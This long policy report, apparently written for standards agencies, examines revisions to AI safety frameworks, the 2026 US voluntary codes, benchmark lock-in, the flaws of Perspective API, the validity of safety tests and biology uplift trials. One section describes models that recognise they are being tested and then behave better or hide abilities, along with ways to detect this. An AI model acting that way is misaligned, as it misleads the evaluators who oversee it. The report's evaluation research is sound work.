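A framework can change after an agency has relied on it. Anthropic and Naver scored highest for specifying how often to test, with 100 and 90 per cent. Anthropic had promised a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of improvements to a model. Naver had aimed for tests every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Both companies dropped these triggers in 2026. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, and Naver assesses models before and after launch.

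Zhu measured how often readers can learn about such changes from the developer's own explanation. He collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks, including files that a developer had replaced without changing the version number. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, promise by promise. He counted a change as material if it altered a promise's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the developer's changelog or announcement would know what had changed and in which direction.

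Three revisions show how Zhu judged whether companies had announced their changes. Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its response to high-risk models and listed this in its changelog, so Zhu counted the change as announced. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not that reviews would be less frequent, so Zhu counted the change as partially announced. OpenAI had promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. It replaced this with a clause that left outside evaluation to its own discretion, and Zhu classed the change as silent because none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned it.

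Developers published some explanation for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which developers fully announced 140 (36 per cent), partially announced 134 (34 per cent) and did not announce 118 (30 per cent). Zhu's headline figure of 64 per cent combines the last two groups. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which had published no explanation for any of them.

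Zhu also found that 75 per cent of the changes to existing promises weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure leaves out 173 newly added promises. When these are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. An agency should therefore not conclude that frameworks are simply getting weaker, but it has good reason to check whether a new promise makes up for an old one.

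The evidence that developers hide bad news is mixed. They failed to fully announce 70 per cent of weakenings but only 52 per cent of strengthenings. If partial announcements count, those figures fall to 33 and 30 per cent. Developers seem to describe weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings, but they are about as likely to mention them.

There are also doubts about the classification. Only Zhu and several versions of Claude, an AI model made by one of the companies in the study, classified the changes, and no second person checked the results independently. The models' classifications often differed from his on whether a change was fully or partially announced. They matched his much better on which changes were completely silent, so the 30 per cent figure is safer to quote.

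An agency that cites a framework can protect itself by naming the version and keeping a copy. The version number alone may not be enough, because in early 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a file that had the same number but no longer covered models that merely match the most advanced ones. The best record of a revision is a redline, a copy with every change marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions. Zhu checked one in full and found that it marked all five material changes in that revision, while Anthropic's written summaries fully explained only three.

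### Anthropic's promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published on 24 February 2026, was its largest revision, but the company did not publish a redline showing the changes. The new version removed a promise to pause training if a model turned out to need stricter security than the company had in place. That promise had applied regardless of what other developers did.

The replacement passage applies when Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

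Anthropic said it wanted to admit the difficulties openly and restructure the policy before its models reached the higher risk levels. It would make unilateral commitments that were hard but achievable in the current environment, and separately describe the risks it thought the whole industry had to deal with together. The Frontier Model Forum has made the related argument that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors carry on with weaker safeguards.

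Critics object that promises tied to competitors' behaviour could let the whole industry lower its standards. Stelling and colleagues reported this concern about an earlier clause, under which Anthropic might reduce its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without them. The objection is stronger for the new passage. If two developers are a month apart, neither has clear evidence of a lasting lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would not require either to wait. The rule would be least likely to require a delay in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest.

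The new rule is also harder to use as a standard. Testers could check the old condition by comparing a model's capabilities with the company's security. To check the new one, they would need to know what competitors are about to release, which they can't learn by testing Anthropic's model.

Anthropic did at least explain the decision in public, which Stelling and colleagues cite as an example of openness. But its explanation, though more than 14,000 words long, did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes Zhu counted in the revision. One of the omitted changes was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

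### The American government codes of 2026

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) publicly lists the promises that companies made to the Biden administration. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

The Trump administration's testing framework of August 2026, which followed an executive order of 2 June, was also voluntary, but the administration withheld the text. On 4 August officials met representatives of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss how the government would review advanced models before launch. There was no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

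On 9 September, a coalition of advocates urged the president to release the framework, so it was still unpublished more than a month after the meeting. In their letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), they described a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to advanced models. Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether the government has applied the framework, because outsiders depend on the government or a developer to disclose a review.

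The second code, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it after a meeting with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes its four points as a mixture of internal controls and outside checks. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models act as their developers intend). They are to give oversight staff enough power to prevent models from hacking into computer systems. Independent auditors are to assess the companies, and an independent committee of each board is to review progress reports on the controls.

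Microsoft's framework makes a useful comparison for both codes.

| Question | Microsoft's framework (2025) | US testing framework (August 2026) | Joint Commitment (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is tested? | Help with weapons, cyber abilities, autonomy | Advanced models, by undisclosed tests | Capabilities, alignment and internal controls |
| When? | At least every six months | Before launch | No known schedule |
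| What result is bad? | Four described risk levels | Undisclosed | No known threshold |
| Who tests or judges? | The company | The federal government | The company, auditors and a board committee |
| What follows? | A pause if the risk cannot be reduced | Undisclosed | No announced penalty |

CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) described the Joint Commitment as a set of voluntary safety standards. It is not a standard in ISO's sense, because no recognised body approved it. It also lacks the detail to work as a de facto standard for testing. Six companies could each hire an auditor, choose different tests and thresholds, and all truthfully report compliance. Its contribution is to governance, because it commits the companies to outside audits and board review, both of which Stelling and colleagues found missing from most frameworks.

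The administration announced no mechanism for enforcing the Joint Commitment. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). By November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Until it does, an agency should treat the Joint Commitment as a promise that nobody has yet shown is being carried out.

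New voluntary codes continue to appear. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles that the Ditchley Foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the foundation describes their purpose as a human-centred approach to AI. An aim that broad can guide a company's policy, but someone would have to turn it into tasks and thresholds before a tester could use it.

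### Whether a secret test can be a standard

There are good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well by remembering the answers. Questions about weapons could also help an attacker. But the rules of the test can still be public. A driving examiner does not have to reveal the route, as long as learners know which skills they must show and which mistakes will fail them.

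The August framework goes further by keeping the rules themselves secret. Secret rules can still work within a closed group. NATO classifies its limits on the stray signals that secure equipment may give off, which a spy could intercept, and approved manufacturers build products to meet them. This works because the customer is a government that knows the limits and can have each product tested against them. The American framework could likewise become a de facto standard among participating companies if the government applies the same tests to all of them.

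It cannot serve the same purpose for anyone else. A new developer cannot prepare for the review, a foreign AI institute cannot repeat it, and a hospital or bank choosing a model cannot tell what passing it means. Researchers cannot check whether the tests measure what the government thinks they measure. The government might also change a threshold between one company's model and the next, and a study like Zhu's could not detect the change because it would have no earlier version to compare.

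The government could solve much of this without releasing any dangerous questions. It could publish the categories of risk, the procedure, the thresholds and the consequences of crossing them, with a version number and a date. For each model it reviewed, it could state which published version it had used and whether the model's safeguards were on.

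## Deciding whether to step in, and when

Once an agency knows which tests and codes developers follow, it has to decide whether to step in. Many common practices work well enough without official help. The case for stepping in is strongest when developers keep using a poor test mainly because other developers use it, which economists call lock-in. Economists have disagreed since the 1980s about how often lock-in does real damage, and an agency can use their arguments to recognise the cases where it could make a difference.

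### How a test can win by chance

The best-known model of lock-in is in the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies. Their preferences differ, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

Suppose AI developers are choosing between two safety tests, A and B. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 7, perhaps because A runs on software they already have. The other half value B at 10 and A at 7. Each existing user adds 1 to a test's value, because a score is more useful when there are other scores to compare it with.

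At first, all developers pick their own favourite. If A gets three users ahead, the two tests are worth the same to a developer who prefers B, and we assume that this developer still picks B. Once A leads by four, even a developer who prefers B picks A. For example, if A has six users and B has two, A is worth 7 + 6 = 13 to that developer and B is worth 10 + 2 = 12. Every newcomer from then on picks A, so B never catches up.

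Until one test is four adopters ahead, each new adopter is equally likely to choose A or B. If T(d) is the average number of further adopters needed to reach that point when A leads B by d, then T(d) = 1 + ½T(d + 1) + ½T(d − 1), with T(4) = T(−4) = 0. The solution is T(d) = 16 − d², so from a tie it takes 16 adopters on average for one test to get four ahead.

The actual number varies a lot. One time in eight, the first four developers all choose the same test, which locks it in. About a quarter of the time, no test has locked in after 20 developers have chosen. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, and with only that many adopters, the chance of lock-in is about 53 per cent.

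Each test wins half the time, regardless of which is sounder. The values of 10 and 7 represent developers' preferences, which may depend more on cost or convenience than on how well a test measures danger. Arthur showed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), using an earlier version of the model, that even an observer who knows everyone's preferences cannot predict the winner without also knowing the order of arrival.

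### The dispute about keyboards

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to the typewriter that Christopher Sholes developed around 1870. Sholes rearranged the keys to stop the metal type bars from jamming. Other inventors soon built machines that avoided the problem, and at the start of the 1880s there were probably only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Then touch typing arrived, and instructors taught it on QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists more reason to learn the layout. By 1905 the main makers of rival machines offered QWERTY too.

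David identified three conditions that produce lock-in. The parts of a system have to fit together, as a keyboard and a typist's training do. The system has to become cheaper or more useful as it spreads. And users must have made investments they cannot easily reverse, such as learning to type. David thought these conditions had trapped typists with an inferior layout. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which suggested that retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard would pay for itself within ten days.

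Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. According to Puffert's survey of the dispute, *Path Dependence*, they showed that claims that Dvorak was dramatically superior rested on dubious experiments, and they cited studies putting its advantage at no more than 6 per cent. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, even argued that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems their designers faced.

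In a later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis separated three situations that people tend to confuse:

- An early choice lasts, but it was as good as any other.
- The choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known at the time, or a switch would now cost more than it is worth.
- People know or could find out that another option is better, a switch would pay, and they still don't make it.

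Liebowitz and Margolis count only the last of these as a market failure, and they think it is very hard to find a real case. People who would gain from a switch have a reason to arrange it. For example, the owner of a better technology can offer early users a low price and earn the money back later. An early lead may also be less secure than Arthur's model suggests. Sony's Betamax video recorder had almost no competition in America for nearly two years, but VHS machines, which could record for longer, outsold it within months of their launch.

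Puffert, who sides partly with David, replies that people often have to choose before anyone knows which option is better, so foresight cannot help them. He also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's explanation of how typing lessons gave QWERTY its lead. But David himself warned that his story did not show how much of the world works this way.

This dispute is useful to an agency mainly because it shows that the right response depends on what prevents a switch. If there is no better test, telling developers to abandon the current one will not help much, and the agency should pay for research. If a better test exists but no developer wants to be the first to give up comparable scores, the agency can arrange for them to switch together. The market may not do this by itself, because many safety tests are free and nobody would profit from subsidising their first users. But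 there are few leading developers, and many already meet through the Frontier Model Forum, so they should be able to reach an agreement much more easily than thousands of typists could have.

### Tests change faster than habits

AI tests fit Arthur's model only in part. In his model, each adopter chooses once and can use only one technology, whereas an AI developer chooses again with every new AI system and can run more than one test. David's condition about investments is also only weakly met, since shared evaluation software makes a new benchmark easy to try.

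The available figures suggest that few tests become locked in. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) identifies 231 benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025. Of these, 63.2 per cent appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5 per cent appeared in a single release. A few became widespread, including GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

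Baack and colleagues studied announcements, which advertise a model's abilities, and left out the technical documents where developers report most safety tests. They also covered only one year, so they could not track how a benchmark's use grew and declined. But safety tests can also disappear quickly, as several of Anthropic's biology tests did.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that benchmarks become entrenched. Once a field adopts one, a high score brings prestige, investment and trust. Developers then design systems to do well on it, and researchers who prefer another measure risk being ignored. Even people who build a rival benchmark usually have to show its worth in terms that users of the old one recognise. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, but Branford and Kraft think the richest companies are partly responsible because they could change the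 system.

This is an argument from political philosophy, illustrated with examples. Branford and Kraft did not measure how long benchmarks last, and their claim is in some tension with the turnover that Baack and colleagues found. Both can be true if developers replace the questions but keep the format. A new benchmark is usually another fixed set of questions that produces a single score for a ranking. Baack and colleagues note that most popular benchmarks still use a fixed, public set of questions, although researchers have long known that such questions can leak into training data. An agency that looked only at the names of tests could see constant change and miss a weakness the tests share.

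### A flawed safety test that stayed in use

Perspective API is the clearest case of a flawed safety test that remained in use for years. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched this free online service in 2017 to rate how "toxic" a text is, from 0 to 1. Researchers used it to check whether language models produced abusive text. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data.

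Perspective's flaws were publicly known. In 2018 Jigsaw itself reported that Perspective rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later researchers found that it scored an insult 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users version numbers. *RealToxicityPrompts* is a widely used benchmark that relies on Perspective's scores. When researchers rescored its prompts with a later version of Perspective, the number labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent. The same update changed the ranking of 37 models on another benchmark. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) warned that such changes made results hard to reproduce and could distort assessments of a model's risk.

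Hartmann and colleagues attribute Perspective's survival partly to network effects like those in Arthur's model. Perspective was free and easy to use, it had Google's name behind it, and each new paper gave the next researcher something to compare with. They infer this from the history and the papers they collected, and did not measure how much each cause contributed. Branford and Kraft use the same example, but Kraft also co-wrote the Hartmann paper, so the two papers are not independent support for the theory.

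Liebowitz and Margolis could fairly object that researchers had no better tool than Perspective, which did badly at detecting hate speech in realistic conditions but still beat the academic alternatives. Hartmann and colleagues think researchers could have built a better one but didn't because universities and funders give little credit for maintaining shared tools. If they are right, the problem was less that researchers refused to switch than that nobody would pay for an alternative, which a standards agency could have helped to fix.

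Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat measurements made with it. Perspective's definition of toxicity will remain in use, because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw supplied.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of haste

Arthur's model can also show the effect of delay. Suppose an agency recommends test B, and this adds 2 to B's value for every developer because regulators are more likely to accept the result. Developers who prefer A now value B at 9 before counting its users, so B needs a lead of only two users to attract everyone. A needs a lead of six. If the agency acts while the tests are tied, B's chance of winning rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

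| A's lead when the agency recommends B | B's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 6 or more | 0% |

Once A is ten users ahead, the recommendation would have to be worth more than 7 to win back even the developers who preferred B at the start, and more than 13 to persuade the others. Arthur similarly concluded that small subsidies for a declining railway achieve nothing, while large ones can drive out the competing road traffic. Meanwhile, developers continue to act on the scores. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that benchmark errors can lead companies to put money into weaker models or hold back better ones.

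But if the agency recommends the wrong test, the sounder test's chance of becoming the standard falls from 50 to 25 per cent. An agency that picks the sounder test 90 per cent of the time, and acts while the tests are tied, raises that test's overall chance to 70 per cent. One that is right half the time leaves it at 50, the same as if it had done nothing. A recommendation has the most effect when a test is new, but that is usually when the agency knows least about the test.

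An official endorsement also has drawbacks that the model leaves out. It gives companies a stronger reason to train for the test. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) describes how people who know the measure start to pursue it at the expense of the goal behind it. It calls for overseers to be able to notice when their instruments are losing accuracy and to reform them. Reform is harder once a committee has to approve every change. If an agency had made Perspective an official measure in 2017, it would have endorsed a tool that Jigsaw could change without notice and then switch off.

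A standards agency can act before it is ready to endorse a test. Arthur suggested that governments could pay people to try promising but less popular technologies. Similarly, an agency could pay evaluators to run tests A and B on the same models and publish both sets of scores. Developers who later switched to B would still have older results to compare with, and the agency would learn which test was sounder before recommending either.

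### A decision procedure

An agency can make the decision in a consistent way by answering four questions about each test and writing down its reasons.

1. **How widely do developers use it?** Count independent developers and compare the figure with last year's. Ask them whether they would still run the test if nobody else did. If many would not, the test may be locked in.
2. **What decisions rest on it?** A score that appears only in advertising matters little. It matters more as one piece of evidence about whether to release a model, and most when it can trigger a safeguard or a legal duty by itself.
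3. **How good is the evidence for it?** The evidence is strong if independent teams get the same results and have shown that scores track the danger in question. It is weak if only the test's makers have examined it, or if they have left known flaws uncorrected.
4. **How easily could a mistake be undone?** Look for version numbers and for someone other than the owner who could keep the test running. Meta, for example, handed its Dynabench testing platform to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. Mistakes are much harder to undo once laws or contracts cite a test.

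How the test is used and what is at stake show whether the agency should act. The evidence shows whether it should support the test or warn people about it, and the last answer shows how firmly it should commit.

| Answers | Response |
|---|---|
| Little rests on the test | Do nothing, and count again in a year |
| Important decisions rest on it, but few developers use it | Check whether it is sound, and pay for trials of rival tests |
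| Wide use, important decisions, weak evidence | Publish a warning about its limits, and support a replacement |
| Wide use, important decisions, mixed evidence, mistakes easy to undo | Publish guidance on how to run it, with a version number and a review date |
| Wide use, important decisions, mixed evidence, mistakes hard to undo | Endorse nothing until an independent check is complete |
| Wide use, important decisions, strong evidence, stable procedure | Propose it to a formal standards body |

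Formal adoption has the strictest conditions because it is the hardest response to reverse. Even if a test meets them, it may contain choices, such as how much danger is acceptable, that a standards committee should leave to others.

### The procedure applied to two tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is widely used, and developers treat it as one of several pieces of evidence when they decide on safeguards. The evidence for it is mixed. Virologists wrote the questions, but a person with the right knowledge may still fail in the laboratory. If relying on the VCT turned out to be a mistake, it would be fairly easy to undo at present, because a developer can run another test alongside it on its next model.

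These answers suggest that the agency should issue guidance. It could recommend a single procedure to replace the several that developers now use, and promise to review its advice after a year. It should also commission an independent check of what the scores predict. A formal standard would be premature, and models might reach the top of the scale before a committee finished writing it. If a legislature proposed to name the VCT in a law, the agency would have to answer the last question again, and it should ask the legislature to wait for the independent check.

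Perspective was also widely used, both to grade models and to choose training data. But the evidence against it is strong, and it will soon be impossible to correct mistakes by rerunning the test. The agency should therefore warn against using Perspective's scores for new safety claims, and against assuming that Detoxify avoids Perspective's problems. It should also help preserve the old results. Hartmann and colleagues have already published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, and they want Jigsaw to release its model versions and the instructions it gave its data labellers. A government agency might have more success with that request than academics.

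An agency using the same procedure in 2018 could have acted much more easily. Use of Perspective was growing, Jigsaw had just published evidence of a serious flaw, and few language model benchmarks depended on the service yet. The agency could have asked Jigsaw to number Perspective's versions and funded a second team to build an alternative.

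## Checking whether a widely used test is sound

Before an agency endorses a widely used test or warns people about it, it has to find out how good the test is. It can check whether the test measures the danger in question, whether the scores predict what people can do outside the test, how precise the scores are, and whether another laboratory gets the same result. It should start with the first check, because precise and repeatable scores are no help if the test measures something else.

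### The claim behind the score

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Safety cannot be observed directly either, so testers have to choose something observable to measure in its place, such as how often a model refuses a harmful request.

A test can be valid for one claim and not for another. A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is good evidence that a model can answer hard questions about laboratory work with viruses. It is weaker evidence that the model would help a novice do that work, and weaker still that the model makes an attack more likely. An agency should therefore write down the claim that developers or ministers draw from a score, and then every assumption that connects the score to the claim.

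Benchmark makers often skip this step. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The papers came from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and were published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and an AI filter cut an initial set of more than 46,000 papers to 522, from which 29 experts selected and assessed the 445.

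Of these papers, 78 per cent defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, as is common for ideas like "harmlessness". Only 53 per cent gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Many relied on questions that were easy to obtain, which can distort a score in ways that are hard to spot. For example, mathematics exams for students without calculators use convenient numbers, so a model's score on those exams may not predict how it handles awkward numbers.

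These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review stops at 2024 and covers conference papers, so it leaves out the VCT and developers' private tests.

### Whether the tasks cover the risk

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They recorded which risks each one covered, how it turned results into a measure of risk, and how its makers connected that measure to real-world harm. To assess coverage, they sorted the benchmarks by how much people already knew about the risk.

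| What the benchmark looks for | Number (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Known risks, with test prompts fixed in advance | 170 |
| New forms of a known risk, for instance through automated attacks | 33 |
| Problems that other researchers had documented but safety testers rarely consider | 5 |
| Risks that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

Testing for known risks is fine as long as nobody reads the score as a measure of safety in general. But only 72 of the 210 benchmarks came with an explicit account of what they left out. About two-thirds of all the benchmarks (143) relied on single exchanges, in which the model gets one message and gives one reply. These benchmarks cannot detect a model that refuses a dangerous request at first but gives in after ten minutes of persuasion.

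Most of the benchmarks also ignored how bad a failure was. In 166 of them, the main or only result was the share of tests that the model passed or failed. Suppose two models each fail 5 prompts out of 100, one by telling offensive jokes and the other by giving usable instructions for a weapon. Both score 95 per cent. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and the makers of just 14 justified their levels with earlier research, an industry standard or something similar.

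A failure rate on test prompts also differs from a failure rate in use, because test makers decide how many prompts of each kind to include. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their example, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of those for sexual content. Requests about self-harm made up 0.05 per cent of a large sample of real chatbot conversations, and requests for sexual content 5.93 per cent. The formula gives about 11 failures per million queries for self-harm (0.022 × 0.0005) and about 9,000 for sexual content (0.152 × 0.0593). The failure rates differ by a factor of seven and the expected number of failures by a factor of about 800. (The table in the paper gives a figure equivalent to 1,200 for sexual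 content, which does not follow from the formula and the inputs.)

The calculation assumes that real users phrase their requests much as the test does, and it counts every failure equally. For catastrophic risks, a rare request may matter most. Yu and colleagues describe their counts of benchmarks as indicative too, because people classified the benchmarks by hand.

An agency can check a test's coverage by asking specialists who haven't seen the test to list the steps or situations that make up a risk, and then matching the test's tasks to the list. For the VCT, the list would include obtaining materials, physical skill, and noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. The test covers only the parts of the list that can be written as questions.

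### Whether the score only tracks general ability

A safety score may rise simply because a model has become more capable overall. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, looked for this problem by testing 26 language models small enough to run on a phone or laptop on five widely used benchmark suites. For most of the safety prompts, another AI model judged each answer, giving it 1 if it was safe, 0 if it was harmful and 0.5 if it was ambiguous. The study produced more than 700,000 judged answers.

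An extreme case shows the problem with the middle score. Suppose one model refuses half of the harmful requests and fully obeys the other half, while a second model answers every request with gibberish. Both average 0.5. Counting ambiguous answers as safe raises the second model's score to 1, and counting them as harmful lowers it to 0, but the first model's score stays at 0.5 either way.

Something similar happened in the real data. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the judge marked 55 per cent of the answers from 16 of the models as ambiguous. A model's rank moved by about seven places out of 16 on average, depending on how Shaik and colleagues counted those answers. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of short and obviously unsafe prompts, only 6 per cent of the answers were ambiguous and the ranks barely moved.

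Ambiguous answers were more common when the model's writing was less fluent or strayed from the question, and less common in models trained to follow instructions. The score therefore partly reflected whether a model could write a clear reply, which Shaik and colleagues call a capability-safety confound. One model scored close to zero on a test of social bias largely because it answered with words such as "Okay" instead of picking A, B or C.

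None of the 26 models had more than 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading systems have. On AirBench, a suite based on government regulations and company policies, larger models gave far fewer ambiguous answers. The study is therefore a warning about using these tests on small models, but it doesn't show that the leading models' scores have the same fault. Also, no person checked the ambiguous answers.

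An agency that has scores for many models on several tests can look for the fault directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two signs of a good measure, both borrowed from the social sciences. A test's scores should correlate strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If an honesty test ranked 20 models almost exactly as a general knowledge exam did, but quite differently from two other honesty tests, it would probably be measuring knowledge.

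Some overlap between a capability test such as the VCT and general tests is natural, because a model that does better in biology usually does better in other subjects too. The agency would then ask whether the VCT measures anything that a cheaper general test does not.

### Leaked answers and recognised tests

A model can also score well because its training data included the questions. This is more likely when a benchmark reuses material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, as Bean and colleagues found about two in five did. Human participants can have the same advantage. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few novices found questions from two of the tests posted in full online, and that the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early.

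The usual check is to have the same experts write new questions of the same kind and difficulty, then compare a model's scores on the two sets. If the model gets 80 per cent on the old questions and 60 per cent on the new ones, while people find both sets equally hard, it has probably memorised some answers. The agency should keep the new questions private, because it can use published questions for this comparison only once.

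It is harder to tell whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that does might behave better than usual in a safety test, or hide an ability in a capability test. After a joint exercise by several countries' AI institutes, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* recommended realistic tasks and tools, partly because they may make a model less likely to notice the simulation. But realistic tools can also make a test riskier. In the exercise's tests of fraud and data leaks, the testers had used imitation tools so that a model trying to send money or private data could not do any real damage.

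Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. They can also run each task twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as placeholder names, and once without them. If the model behaves differently, its score reflects how it acts when it detects a test. If it behaves the same way, the result is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

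### Whether question tests predict real help

The second check is whether test scores predict what happens in practice. For biological risk, governments want to know whether a model that answers test questions well would also help an untrained person in a laboratory. Researchers can find out with an uplift study, which compares people who have AI with people who don't.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, describes the evidence as mixed, with larger effects in computer tasks than in laboratory work. It draws largely on two studies published in February 2026. One is by Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Scale AI or at SecureBio, which helped build the VCT. The other, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, reports a laboratory trial that the research group Active Site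 ran in Massachusetts.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments | 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates |
| Tasks | Eight sets of written and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest | Five practical tasks in a laboratory over eight weeks |
| Comparison | AI models and the internet, or the internet alone | AI models and the internet, or the internet alone |
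| Who got AI | Chance decided for 47 people; the other 10 alternated | Chance decided for everyone |
| Main result | About 17 per cent correct with AI and 5 per cent without | 5.2 per cent finished the core tasks with AI and 6.6 per cent without |

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices scored 27.7 per cent on the VCT with AI and 5.1 per cent without it. The novices with AI outscored virologists without it, who had averaged about 22 per cent. However, novices with AI did worse than experts on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, and AI gave no measurable advantage on a long virology task for which everyone received a key scientific paper.

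The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 per cent alone, while novices using AI scored 25.3 per cent. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how well a novice will do with a model, even when the novice only has to answer the same questions.

The laboratory trial was a harder test of prediction. Hong and colleagues chose tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus, and gave participants goals but no instructions. Everyone worked in four-hour sessions on a computer the researchers provided. The group with AI could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

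Hong and colleagues picked those models partly for their high scores on tests such as the VCT. Even so, only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with it and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

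The trial does not show that AI was useless, because too few people in either group finished for the comparison to be informative. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. The result is consistent with AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter of what it was without AI, or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

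The headline figures from the two studies are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. An increase from 5 to 17 or 18 per cent means about three and a half times as many correct answers. Because "uplift" can refer to any of these quantities, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term. An agency should ask for both groups' success rates, which are harder to misread.

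Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the benchmark scores and the laboratory results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may miss wrong answers. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Yet people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so practice alone may not close the gap.

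This evidence supports using the VCT to screen models. A high score is a reason to commission an uplift study and does not replace one. Nobody yet knows how much extra help each ten points on the VCT represents, because finding out would take several trials of models with different scores. The existing trial used models from mid-2025, which today's models far surpass, so it gives no assurance about newer ones.

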